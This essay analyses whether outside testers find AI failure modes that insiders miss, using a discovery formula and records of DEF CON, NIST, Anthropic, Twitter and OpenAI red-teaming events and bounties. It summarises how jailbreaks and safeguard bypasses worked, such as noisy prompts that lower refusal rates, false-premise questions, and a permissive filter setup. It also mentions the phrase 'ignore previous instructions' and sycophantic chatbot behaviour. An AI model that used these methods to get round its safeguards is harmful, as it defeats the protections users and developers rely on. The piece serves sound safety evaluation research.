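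She also objected to the simulation. It does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since every solver can get stuck at the second-highest point if the highest is out of range. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

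Some of these objections have held up better than others. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the problem with ties is easy to work around, and that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. Grim, Singer and colleagues also reran the simulation 1,000 times with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time.

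But Grim and colleagues found a different problem. Because the values around the circle are random, a solver that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next. The "best" solvers were just lucky, whereas a real expert should do well on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill could carry over from one problem to another, teams of experts typically beat the more diverse teams.

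Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but give a more mundane explanation of the simulation. In nearly half of their runs, the ten random solvers together had all 12 possible jumps, so the team could try every one. On problems with more structure, the best solvers did better when the team was small and the task simple, and random teams did slightly better when the team was larger and the task more complex. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also argues that ability can beat diversity in a fair comparison.

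In the latest reply, *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), Barrett concedes that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases, but defends the idea of "baton-passing", in which one person makes progress from where another got stuck. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than "diversity trumps ability", and an organiser can't use it to decide whom to invite.

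Reijula and Kuorikoski's explanation may matter more for AI testing than the theorem does. If a random team wins by trying everything, we learn little about ability. But someone looking for unknown failures wants to try as close to everything as possible.

### A contest keeps one entry, a search keeps every find

A firm that posts a problem on InnoCentive usually needs only the best solution, but a company looking for flaws can use every distinct failure mode reported. Suppose two experts find the same five failure modes, and a novice finds one that both experts missed. The novice would lose a contest for the best tester, but adds more than the second expert, who found nothing new.

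Overlap matters in solution contests too, since ten people who try the same failed method are little better than one. But a contest entrant needs enough skill to beat every other entry, while a tester only has to find a flaw the others missed.

This makes it possible to write down a formula for a tester's marginal discovery. For each failure mode, let *p* be the chance that any one insider finds it and *q* the chance that the new tester does. An insider misses the mode with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* insiders working separately all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The new tester adds the mode only if all of them missed it and the tester finds it. Adding up over all the failure modes gives:

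marginal discovery = Σ *q*(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a chatbot has 12 failure modes. Eight are ordinary, and an insider has a 30% chance of finding each one. Four are obscure, and an insider has a 1% chance of finding each one. An outsider has a 5% chance of finding each of the 12. Working alone, an insider finds 8 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.01 = 2.44 modes on average, about four times as many as an outsider, who finds 12 × 0.05 = 0.60.

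The table shows how many new failure modes the next tester would add. The last column is for a weaker outsider, who has only a 0.5% chance of finding each obscure mode.

| Insiders who have already tested | Another insider adds | An outsider adds | A weaker outsider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
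| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Once eight insiders have tested, an outsider can expect to find more new failure modes than another insider would. After ten, the insiders have probably found nearly all the ordinary modes, and almost all those left are obscure. The first insider would find about 20% of the modes, but the eleventh can expect to find fewer than 3% of those that remain, while an outsider would still find 5%. Ten more insiders would together find 0.57 new modes on average, compared with 1.54 for ten outsiders.

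The outsider in this example is just as bad at finding obscure failures as ordinary ones. Their advantage comes entirely from being less bad than insiders at finding the failures insiders miss. The weaker outsider is worse than an insider at finding every failure mode, so they lose this advantage, and no amount of earlier testing would make them the better choice.

### The same problem in software

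Software engineers worked out the principle behind this example decades ago, while trying to make critical systems reliable. Some had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would rarely fail together. In experiments, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation was that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For flight-control software, landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. Two teams that never speak to each other may still both get the wind shear wrong. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs difficult. If one team's hard cases are the other's easy ones, their programs could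 fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to finding faults in a single program. They define a method's difficulty for a given fault as the probability that the method misses it, which is 1 − *p* for an insider in the example above. Using the same method twice always leaves at least as many faults as independence would suggest, because a fault that survived the first attempt is probably a hard one for that method. For two different methods, A and B, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is:

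(A's average difficulty × B's average difficulty) + the covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to find the faults the other misses. In the invented example, it is zero for an insider and the ordinary outsider, because the outsider finds every failure mode equally difficult. It is positive for an insider and the weaker outsider, because the obscure modes are harder for both. A psychiatrist who rarely finds ordinary jailbreaks but often spots replies that feed a delusion would make it negative, and would be worth inviting much earlier.

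Littlewood and colleagues admit that negative covariance may be unlikely between separately written programs, but they think it is more plausible, and would be easier to estimate, between methods of finding faults. Estimating it for AI testing would require knowing which failure modes each tester found, including the duplicates.

### When the outsider is worth inviting

In the model, an outsider is more useful than another insider only if insiders have already searched thoroughly and some obscure failure modes exist. A company that has barely tested its chatbot would gain far more from another insider. If there were one obscure failure mode instead of four, an outsider would not be more useful until 12 insiders had tested, and if there were none, an outsider would never be more useful.

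Finally, the outsider has to be enough better than insiders at finding obscure modes to make up for being worse at finding ordinary ones. After ten insiders have tested the system, the outsider needs about a 2.6% chance of finding each obscure mode, compared with an insider's 1%. Field distance alone doesn't guarantee this. A solution neighbour, such as an accountant testing a chatbot that gives tax advice, is more likely to achieve it.

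The formula also assumes every tester puts in the same effort. People who enter open contests often work for a few hours, while employees may test for weeks. If the outsider worked half as long and their chances fell by half as a result, they would add just under 0.10 modes after ten insiders, slightly less than another insider would. Staff may also need more time to triage an outsider's reports, and a count of hours per find should include that time.

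The formula also counts all failures equally, although some do far more damage than others. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method could be very good at finding small faults and very poor at finding large ones. In the example, the outsider's advantage after ten insiders lasts only if an obscure failure matters at least two-fifths as much as an ordinary one. It might matter much more if it leads a vulnerable user to harm themselves, or much less if it affects only a strange prompt that nobody would write. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that even engineers who know a lot about a fault usually can't predict how much fixing it will improve reliability.

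The least realistic assumption is probably that insiders work independently. Insiders who trained together and use the same test sets are likely to miss the same things. In the extreme case, there would be a 30% chance that every insider finds a given ordinary mode and a 70% chance that they all miss it. Ten insiders would then miss an average of 5.6 of the eight ordinary modes, rather than the 0.2 the formula predicts. An outsider would add 0.46 modes, and another insider only 0.04.

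Coordination has the opposite effect, because insiders can read each other's reports and agree that one person will test long conversations while another tests Korean. A well-run team would therefore leave fewer failures for outsiders to find. The formula ignores coordination, so Thompson's objection about copies that all paint the same wall applies here too. Outsiders can also overlap, especially if they learn their attacks from the same online guides. In that case, ten of them would add fewer than the 1.54 modes calculated above.

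## What have public red-teaming events found, and who found it?

Public red-teaming events have produced tens of thousands of bad outputs and some new attack methods, but very few failure modes that developers had clearly missed. Organisers usually publish totals without describing the participants, so it is hard to tell who made the discoveries. The best-documented event took place in 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. One of its two top prizes went to a website bug hunter who was new to AI, and the other to a researcher with a PhD in computer science and AI.

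### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON could attack language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. AI Village, a largely volunteer group that runs AI events at the convention, organised the exercise with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The organisers reported 2,244 participants in their press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire).

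The US government backed the event and had high hopes for it. According to The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the contest showed that outside red teaming could help identify AI risks on a large scale. However, in *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of a later contest, the organisers wrote that the 2023 event "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws".

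The format of the Defcon contest made it unlikely that players would discover a new failure mode. In this capture the flag event, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and nearly every task named the failure to look for. For example, players had to make a model get a sum wrong, invent a landmark, or reveal a hidden credit card number. One task asked for attacks that were not on a handout of known techniques, but success still meant getting a harmful reply, so players could normally show only a new way to get one.

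The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations. Players submitted 6,384 for grading, and graders accepted 2,702. Some news stories, including ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, wrongly gave the number of accepted submissions as the total. The table combines that article's success rates with the slides' conversation counts.

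| Task | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Players submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so a 76% success rate does not mean that the chatbots got three quarters of their sums wrong. The rates also combine very different systems, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied models with extra layers of protection, and the published data do not identify the companies. That caveat comes from the organisers' transparency report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative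 AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

The most useful finding was that asking an ordinary question with a false assumption in it worked much better than telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions. That trick was well known at the time, but it failed in all 580 attempts. One player asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot described the country's large iron ore reserves. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a co-author of the report, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe.

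Her warning came about a year before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence that insiders had missed the failure. The organisers had already listed several kinds of misinformation among the tasks, and nobody published what the eight companies knew beforehand.

Little has been published about participants' backgrounds. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 US states, and the slides list the three winners' usernames and scores. But neither the slides nor the transparency report's summary sorts participants by field or occupation, and the summary refers to all 2,244 of them as "hackers". AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* mentions "a range of backgrounds" but gives no figures. These sources don't show whether people from distant fields did better or worse than security engineers.

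If everyone used one full session, players spent about 1,870 hours in total, or roughly 42 minutes for each accepted submission. The credit card task attracted 2,350 conversations. Speakers of other languages would have had the clearest advantage in finding harmful behaviour that the model showed in another language but not in English, and that task attracted only 414.

At a trial run at Howard University a month earlier, one organiser could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that no one person could grade such a contest. This matters because an unusual finding is of little use if the judges do not recognise it.

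Besides finding new failures, AI Village wanted to increase the number of people who understood both machine learning and the culture of security research. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also recommends public participation to make people aware of how generative AI might fail. A contest can build this expertise and awareness even if developers learn nothing new from it.

### DEF CON 2024

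CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the next year's event "less flashy and more procedural". Participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead of eight companies' chatbots. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful requests and replies. The organisers asked participants to show that something was wrong with, or missing from, OLMo's *model card*, a document that explains what a model is for and how well it performs, but gave them no list of tasks.

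*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public red-teaming event from the judges' perspective. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports. The judges, from the Allen Institute and its safety-testing partner, the UL Research Institutes, assessed whether each reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card.

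The judges rejected most reports at the first stage of review because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common problem was that a participant had submitted only one new example of a known failure mode. McGregor and colleagues wanted evidence of a new, systematic failure mode.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 attempts to catch it misbehaving. A single failure therefore doesn't contradict a model card that reports some failures. If the card gives a 90% refusal rate for malicious requests, 500 such requests should produce about 50 harmful replies. A tester who gets 150 has found a discrepancy that needs explaining, provided that the requests are varied, because running one prompt 500 times would mostly measure how the model responds to that prompt.

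After the first half-day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that showed the model card needed to change. Such a report was much harder to produce than a single bad reply, since it took many prompts and usually some programming. The organisers also added a $50 tier for a single prompt that made the model contradict its card. Many participants were new to testing AI and could find such prompts but needed more time to build a full argument, so the smaller payment gave them a reason to continue.

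The judges then went back over the existing reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could have produced jailbreaks in bulk and collected $50 for each, so the judges stopped accepting them for that lower tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a general weakness.

McGregor and colleagues put the total paid at $7,400 out of a possible $10,000. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts it at $7,850, paid to 48 people, or roughly one participant in ten.

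Neither source gives the number of accepted reports, but the payments limit how many could have earned the higher bounty of $500. The top earner received $2,350, including two $500 bounties, which leaves $5,500 for the other 47 people. If each of them got at least $50, that accounts for another $2,350, and the remaining $3,150 could raise at most seven of those payments to $500. At most nine of the 200 reports could therefore have earned $500, and the limit would be lower if some of the money went to another bonus.

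### The two winners

The top earner, Dustin Farley, won a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. In his *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he describes himself as fairly new to AI, which he had used mainly for creative projects. He had reported flaws in websites before. On the first day he asked at the judges' table what a model card was, and according to the Almanack he had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

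Farley's case is the best evidence from these events that someone outside AI can make a useful discovery. He found that adding noise to a prompt made the model less likely to refuse malicious requests. The organisers added to the model card that this can reduce the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%. His other $500 report showed that OLMo would often provide code for attacking websites.

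But Farley was a solution neighbour, because website bug hunters regularly try unexpected inputs to see what breaks, and they know what malicious website code looks like. His friend Mike Takahashi had also been collecting jailbreaks and shared them with him. Farley's first discovery was only a new way to get forbidden content, and in his second, he measured how often the model failed to refuse what it was already supposed to.

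He put in far more effort than most people would at a convention. On the first night he worked until 3 a.m., running 20 prompts 25 times each, and on the second he submitted his last report ten minutes before midnight. The discovery also depended on insiders' time. The judges returned his early reports with advice, and staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute showed him how to use the programming tool he needed. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

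Colin Shea-Blymyer won the other top prize, for the best single report. He was an outsider only in the organisational sense. McGregor and colleagues call him "the policy researcher", and he works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but his staff page, CSET's *Colin Shea-Blymyer*, lists a doctorate in computer science and AI and research on attacks against machine-learning systems.

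In his account for CSET, Shea-Blymyer says he began by trying to jailbreak the model, as he would with any new one. After talking to an organiser, he decided to attack the model card instead. He noticed that the card had no information on whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, and remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research. So he asked OLMo to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which does not exist. OLMo produced a bill number and a description of what the law covered.

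The judges asked Shea-Blymyer to extend his eight prompts to 20. His final report showed that the model gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and invented legal documents. The organisers changed the model card to warn users about professional advice. Shea-Blymyer says he won because his report showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses, whereas a jailbreak would have shown only that it sometimes misbehaved.

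This report was better than most, but it did not reveal a failure that insiders had missed. One task at the 2023 contest was to make a chatbot invent a US law. Other Allen Institute documentation, which participants had not seen, already said that OLMo was not meant for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer later learned that the safeguards should have refused his requests. He had found that the safeguards did not work and that the model card left out the warning about legal advice.

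Some of those omissions were deliberate. AI Village writes that it "intentionally produced a model card with few details" so that participants could find the gaps. McGregor and colleagues also discovered, while reading the reports, that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they expected. The system sent harmful requests back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking them. This made jailbreaks easier, so some of the successful ones may reflect the event's setup more than the models.

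McGregor and colleagues say that participants found jailbreaks that the safety programme for OLMo and WildGuard had not accounted for. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, says in the Almanack that participants also wrote better tests on security topics than the existing ones. Both findings are what one would expect from hackers, whose expertise is close to this kind of failure.

The same concentration of expertise probably limited what they found. Most reports were about getting around safeguards, although participants could also have reported harmless behaviour that contradicted the card. McGregor and colleagues suggest that they could judge every submission partly because of "the homogeneity of hacker experience". They expect that a wider group of users would send more varied reports, some of which only specialists could assess. On the second day, the organisers required all submissions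 to be in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This rule excluded most failures that only speakers of other languages would notice.

Of these events, this one comes closest to providing the three records. The original model card was a dated, public list of what the developers said they knew, even if it was incomplete. The software logged every prompt and reply, so the organisers could estimate how much work each person did. The record of participants' backgrounds is missing for everyone except two winners, out of 495 people. That is too few to tell whether newcomers to AI found more per hour than specialists, or whether Farley was an exception.

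### The NIST pilot and the top 30

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online contest with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that any US resident aged 18 or over could enter and that 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited ethicists, legal professionals and policymakers as well as AI and security specialists.

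In the contest's three scenarios, participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant invent facts, and a TV and film guide reveal spoilers. According to the instructions in NIST (2025), these failures stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. The scenarios needed no technical knowledge, and someone with a food allergy might have had an advantage in testing the meal planner. But the organisers had again decided in advance what would count as a failure.

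NIST published its results a year later in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. Annotators examined 508 conversations. In the judgements NIST describes as calibrated, they found 49 violations of the applications' rules and 218 cases with no violation. It is hard to judge the contest from these figures because they combine red teaming with ordinary use and prewritten prompts. Kennedy and colleagues also mention only three models, so the two accounts may cover somewhat different sessions.

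After each scenario, NIST used a questionnaire to ask red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed. It did not ask about their profession or field, though the organisers could have collected that at registration. It did ask whether they had produced harmful results outside the original scenario, a useful question for studying unknown failures. NIST's published example scores use two of the red teamers' answers, but not that one. NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026.

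The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Working in two teams, they tested office software and other AI products from four companies or developers. Kennedy and colleagues say the testers came from "a broad spectrum of backgrounds, cultures, and disciplines", but give no breakdown. They also don't say how many failures either event found or which ones the developers already knew about. They conclude that such exercises can supply governments and smaller companies with diverse and capable testers. This may be true, but the paper contains no figures to support it.

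Choosing the top 30 scorers makes sense for finding people who are good at breaking chatbots, but less clearly for finding failures that others miss. The highest scorers on three set tasks may have succeeded in similar ways, and a mediocre scorer who found one strange failure outside the scenarios would not have qualified. The pilot's questionnaire could have identified such people.

### Events since 2025

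Contests have since become much larger but not much better at revealing unknown failures. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long public challenge to attack AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successful attacks and $171,800 in prizes.

The organisers chose 44 harmful behaviours for participants to elicit from 22 models. This gives 968 combinations of model and behaviour, so the 62,000 successful attacks averaged 64 per combination. At most 968 of them, under 2%, could have been the first to show that a particular model would behave in a particular way. The others may have included new methods, and a large collection of attacks can be very useful for training defences, but the contest could not add new behaviours to the organisers' list.

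Skill also varies widely within large crowds. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, from the bug-bounty company HackerOne, describes a contest with more than 200 players, in which about 98% of active players completed the introductory task and 34% completed the last one. Around a third of participants solved everything, while many solved very little. A headcount would therefore greatly overstate the effort behind the harder finds. The published summary doesn't link these results to players' fields.

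Developers' responses are another gap in the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* criticises OpenAI for not explaining how it acts on the findings of its open challenge. A government-run contest in Singapore, which focuses on languages and cultures, may provide more detail. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) promises a full report later in the year.

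AI Village has moved furthest from set tasks. After the OLMo event, its organisers realised that the tests behind the model card could be wrong and give false assurance about a model's behaviour. They designed their third contest to pay people for finding errors and gaps in such tests. For example, a participant could report that a test of medical advice omits pregnant patients, a gap that a midwife might be better placed than a hacker to find.

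When AI Village announced this contest for DEF CON 2025, it argued that a large crowd working creatively can find more problems than a few experts. On the contest's page, AI Village still says the contest will run online "in about a month", and its programme page lists no results.

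## Do bug bounties for AI models reach people outside the field?

Bug bounties for AI models mostly don't reach people outside the field. AI companies that pay for jailbreaks usually choose people who have already shown they can attack a model, and the bounties open to anyone pay mainly for security flaws. The clearest exception is a small contest in 2021, in which Twitter asked an open question and got answers that went beyond its own findings. Even there, the known winners included an AI start-up and a graduate student at a technical university.

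### What a new hunter adds

Companies paid outsiders to find bugs in ordinary software long before they did so for chatbots. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) collected the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid up to February 2016. The number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of bug hunters raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters would have about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs.

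Individual hunters stopped finding bugs much sooner. In the researchers' basic model, a hunter who finds one bug has a constant chance β, less than 1, of finding another, and the same chance after each further find. The chance that a hunter stops after exactly *k* further finds is then β^*k*(1 − β). If β were 0.5, only one hunter in eight would find at least three more.

In the data, the chance of finding a *k*-th bug within a single programme fell in proportion to *k*^−1.85, while the hunter's total reward rose in proportion to *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to *k*^−0.45, which drops by about 27% between the fifth bug and the tenth. For hunters who spread their work over all the programmes, the same calculation gives a rise of about 14% over that range. It therefore made sense for hunters to move on to other programmes, and many seem to have done so.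 In the simplest regression, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that a programme should spend more on recruiting people who have never taken part and less on keeping those who have done well. They criticise Uber for using its bounty to identify future employees, which could put off anyone who doesn't expect a job offer. They argue that Uber treated hunters as interchangeable, when hunters complement one another because each has a different mix of skills and ways of thinking.

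This fits the earlier model of marginal discovery, in which each additional tester of the same kind adds less. But the researchers counted finds and did not measure hunters' skills or habits of thought. They also had no data on hours, so a hunter who stopped may have run out of ideas or moved on to something else. And software with many bugs may attract many hunters, which would produce the same link between bugs and hunters even if each new person added little.

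More importantly for AI, a "new" hunter in this study is someone new to the programme. Most had probably been looking for bugs in other companies' software recently, and Maillart and colleagues note that the work generally takes a high level of programming skill. Their results are a good argument for inviting more hackers, but not much of an argument for inviting people from other fields, such as lawyers.

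### The bounty on Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented AI bounty tested Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In its 2024 call for participants, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company asked for experienced AI security researchers or people with "demonstrated expertise in identifying jailbreaks in language models".

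*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic chose participants for its bug bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications. The form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions, and Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's own models, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the 399 applicants with the highest scores, about half the total, and six people outside this process. Of these 405 people, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

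Applicants also described themselves as "new and looking to get started", part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most of the people Anthropic invited had jailbroken models before, and a fair number hunted bugs full time. The group also included professors, academic researchers, contractors and what Sharma and colleagues call "motivated newcomers", so the vetting let in some people without a track record.

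However, the question about experience doesn't measure how many came from distant fields. A chemist, a novelist and a computer science student would all have given the same answer if they had never tried a jailbreak. A full-time bounty hunter might also have come from a distant field, such as nursing.

Participants had to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with 69 participants' own reports, in which people may have overstated their time. The average was about 26 hours per active participant, a little less than the 33 hours that losing solvers on InnoCentive reported.

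Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic received 113 reports and analysed 85, excluding those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a later version. No report contained all ten answers, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers combined each person's reports, the most successful participant had six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

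Anthropic traced one report's apparent complete success to a mistake in how it had deployed the filters. The researchers also concluded that the best-scoring reports had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. These two problems were closer to things insiders had missed than most of the partial jailbreaks were, and neither was a target of the bounty. Sharma and colleagues don't identify the people whose reports exposed them.

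Anthropic could have tested whether experience predicted success, because it had each applicant's stated experience, a skill score, and a best result out of ten. But Sharma and colleagues do not relate these measures to one another in their results or in their account of recruitment. They give the experience of everyone Anthropic invited, including the 222 people who never became active.

A comparison would also have been hard to interpret because Anthropic had mostly turned away applicants with low skill scores, leaving a group more alike than the original 800. If experience had made no difference within that group, it could have meant that experience is irrelevant to jailbreaking or that everyone admitted already had enough of it.

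### A week open to the public

Anthropic then opened a version of the test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this round, which the table compares with the earlier one. The hours per person are calculated from the totals.

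| | Invited round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Entries that answered all of them | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Participants in the public round succeeded in fewer hours, but the two rounds differed in more than who could enter. The filters in the invited round were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and Anthropic had since developed a much less restrictive version. The public round had fewer questions and covered only one type of weapon. It also gave players immediate feedback from an automatic grader, whereas most people in the invited round got one retry per report. Any of these differences, rather than the round's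 openness, could explain why four entries cleared all the levels.

The participant count also seems to leave out people who tried the first question and gave up. Anthropic reports 339 "jailbreakers", which is exactly the number of users who passed that question. The missing people probably include most of the true beginners, so four successes out of 339 overstates an ordinary entrant's chances.

Anthropic named the five people behind the four successful entries but did not give their fields or jobs. It said the interest came from "the AI security community", which suggests that the contest attracted mostly experienced attackers even though anyone could enter. That wouldn't be surprising, since Anthropic announced the contest alongside a technical paper about jailbreaks.

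### Twitter's open question

In October 2020, users complained that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter tested the software, confirmed that it did not treat everyone fairly, and in May 2021 began showing standard photos uncropped.

That summer Twitter (2021) released the cropping model with its code and offered prizes for potential harms "beyond what we identified ourselves". Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter during the week from 30 July to 6 August. The prizes totalled $7,000 (Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021), less than half of what Anthropic later offered for a single report.

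Bogdan Kulynych won first prize in Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty challenge. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) identifies him as a graduate student at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* quotes his finding that the image-cropping software favoured slim, young, smooth-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces. HALT AI, a start-up in Toronto, won second place for showing that the software cropped elderly and disabled people out of photos. Roya Pakzad, the founder of Taraaz Research, came third, according to Lifewire's *Twitter shares results of algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

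Pakzad fed the software memes with text in two languages, and it tended to keep the Latin script and crop out the Arabic. Twitter also gave a prize for the most innovative entry to someone who looked for bias in how the software treated emoji, according to the company's announcements in DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*.

These findings are better candidates for failure modes that insiders missed than anything in the jailbreak bounties. They all arose from the same scoring system, but cropping out an Arabic caption harms different people, and in a different way, than cropping out a Black face. Twitter had also published its own assessment before the contest, so there was a record of what insiders had found by then. Staff may still have suspected some of these problems without writing them down.

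Twitter wrote in its own review, which Predictive Analytics World reposted, that the results "confirmed our hypothesis: we can't solve these challenges alone". Twitter ran the contest hoping to show this, so it was not a neutral judge of the outcome. It had also begun to abandon automatic cropping before the results came in, which made them more useful as a demonstration than for fixing the system.

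The contest is weaker evidence about whether distance from the field helps. Kulynych and HALT AI both appear to have had technical backgrounds. Pakzad's entry required familiarity with a second script, which usually comes from lived experience. Reports on the contest don't describe the losing entrants, so it is impossible to tell whether entrants from other fields did unusually well.

The format probably deterred many people outside the field. Entrants had to build their own assessment from the model and its code, using both numbers and qualitative argument. A retired teacher who noticed that the site kept cropping her out of family photos would have needed a programmer's help to enter, though her observation might have been as valuable as the winning entries. This suggests that a bounty open to everyone can still select for technical skill.

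OpenAI ran a similarly open contest in August 2025, with far more money. The $500,000 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, invited people to find previously undetected flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. As in Twitter's contest, entrants could choose what kind of failure to look for, and OpenAI didn't need to control access to the model. But Kaggle's regular users analyse data and train models, so the choice of website favoured people close to the field. Tech Policy Press also complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how it acts on the findings, which makes it hard to tell which of them were new to the company.

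### Who can enter in 2026

The largest AI companies have since made some of their bounties more open, mostly those for security flaws. Anthropic made a private security bounty public in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI has raised its top security reward to nearly $172,000 and is planning a "sprint" with outside researchers. Anyone can in principle win money from a security bounty, but the work still requires a security researcher's skills.

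OpenAI (2026) also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions. An attack that hijacks another person's agent has to work at least half the time to qualify. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, some of which OpenAI handles through private campaigns.

Other failures may qualify case by case, if the report shows a direct path to user harm and a discrete step that would fix it. Requiring a discrete fix could exclude much of what people from distant fields notice. A psychiatrist who found that a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions over weeks of conversation could describe the harm, but might have no discrete fix to suggest.

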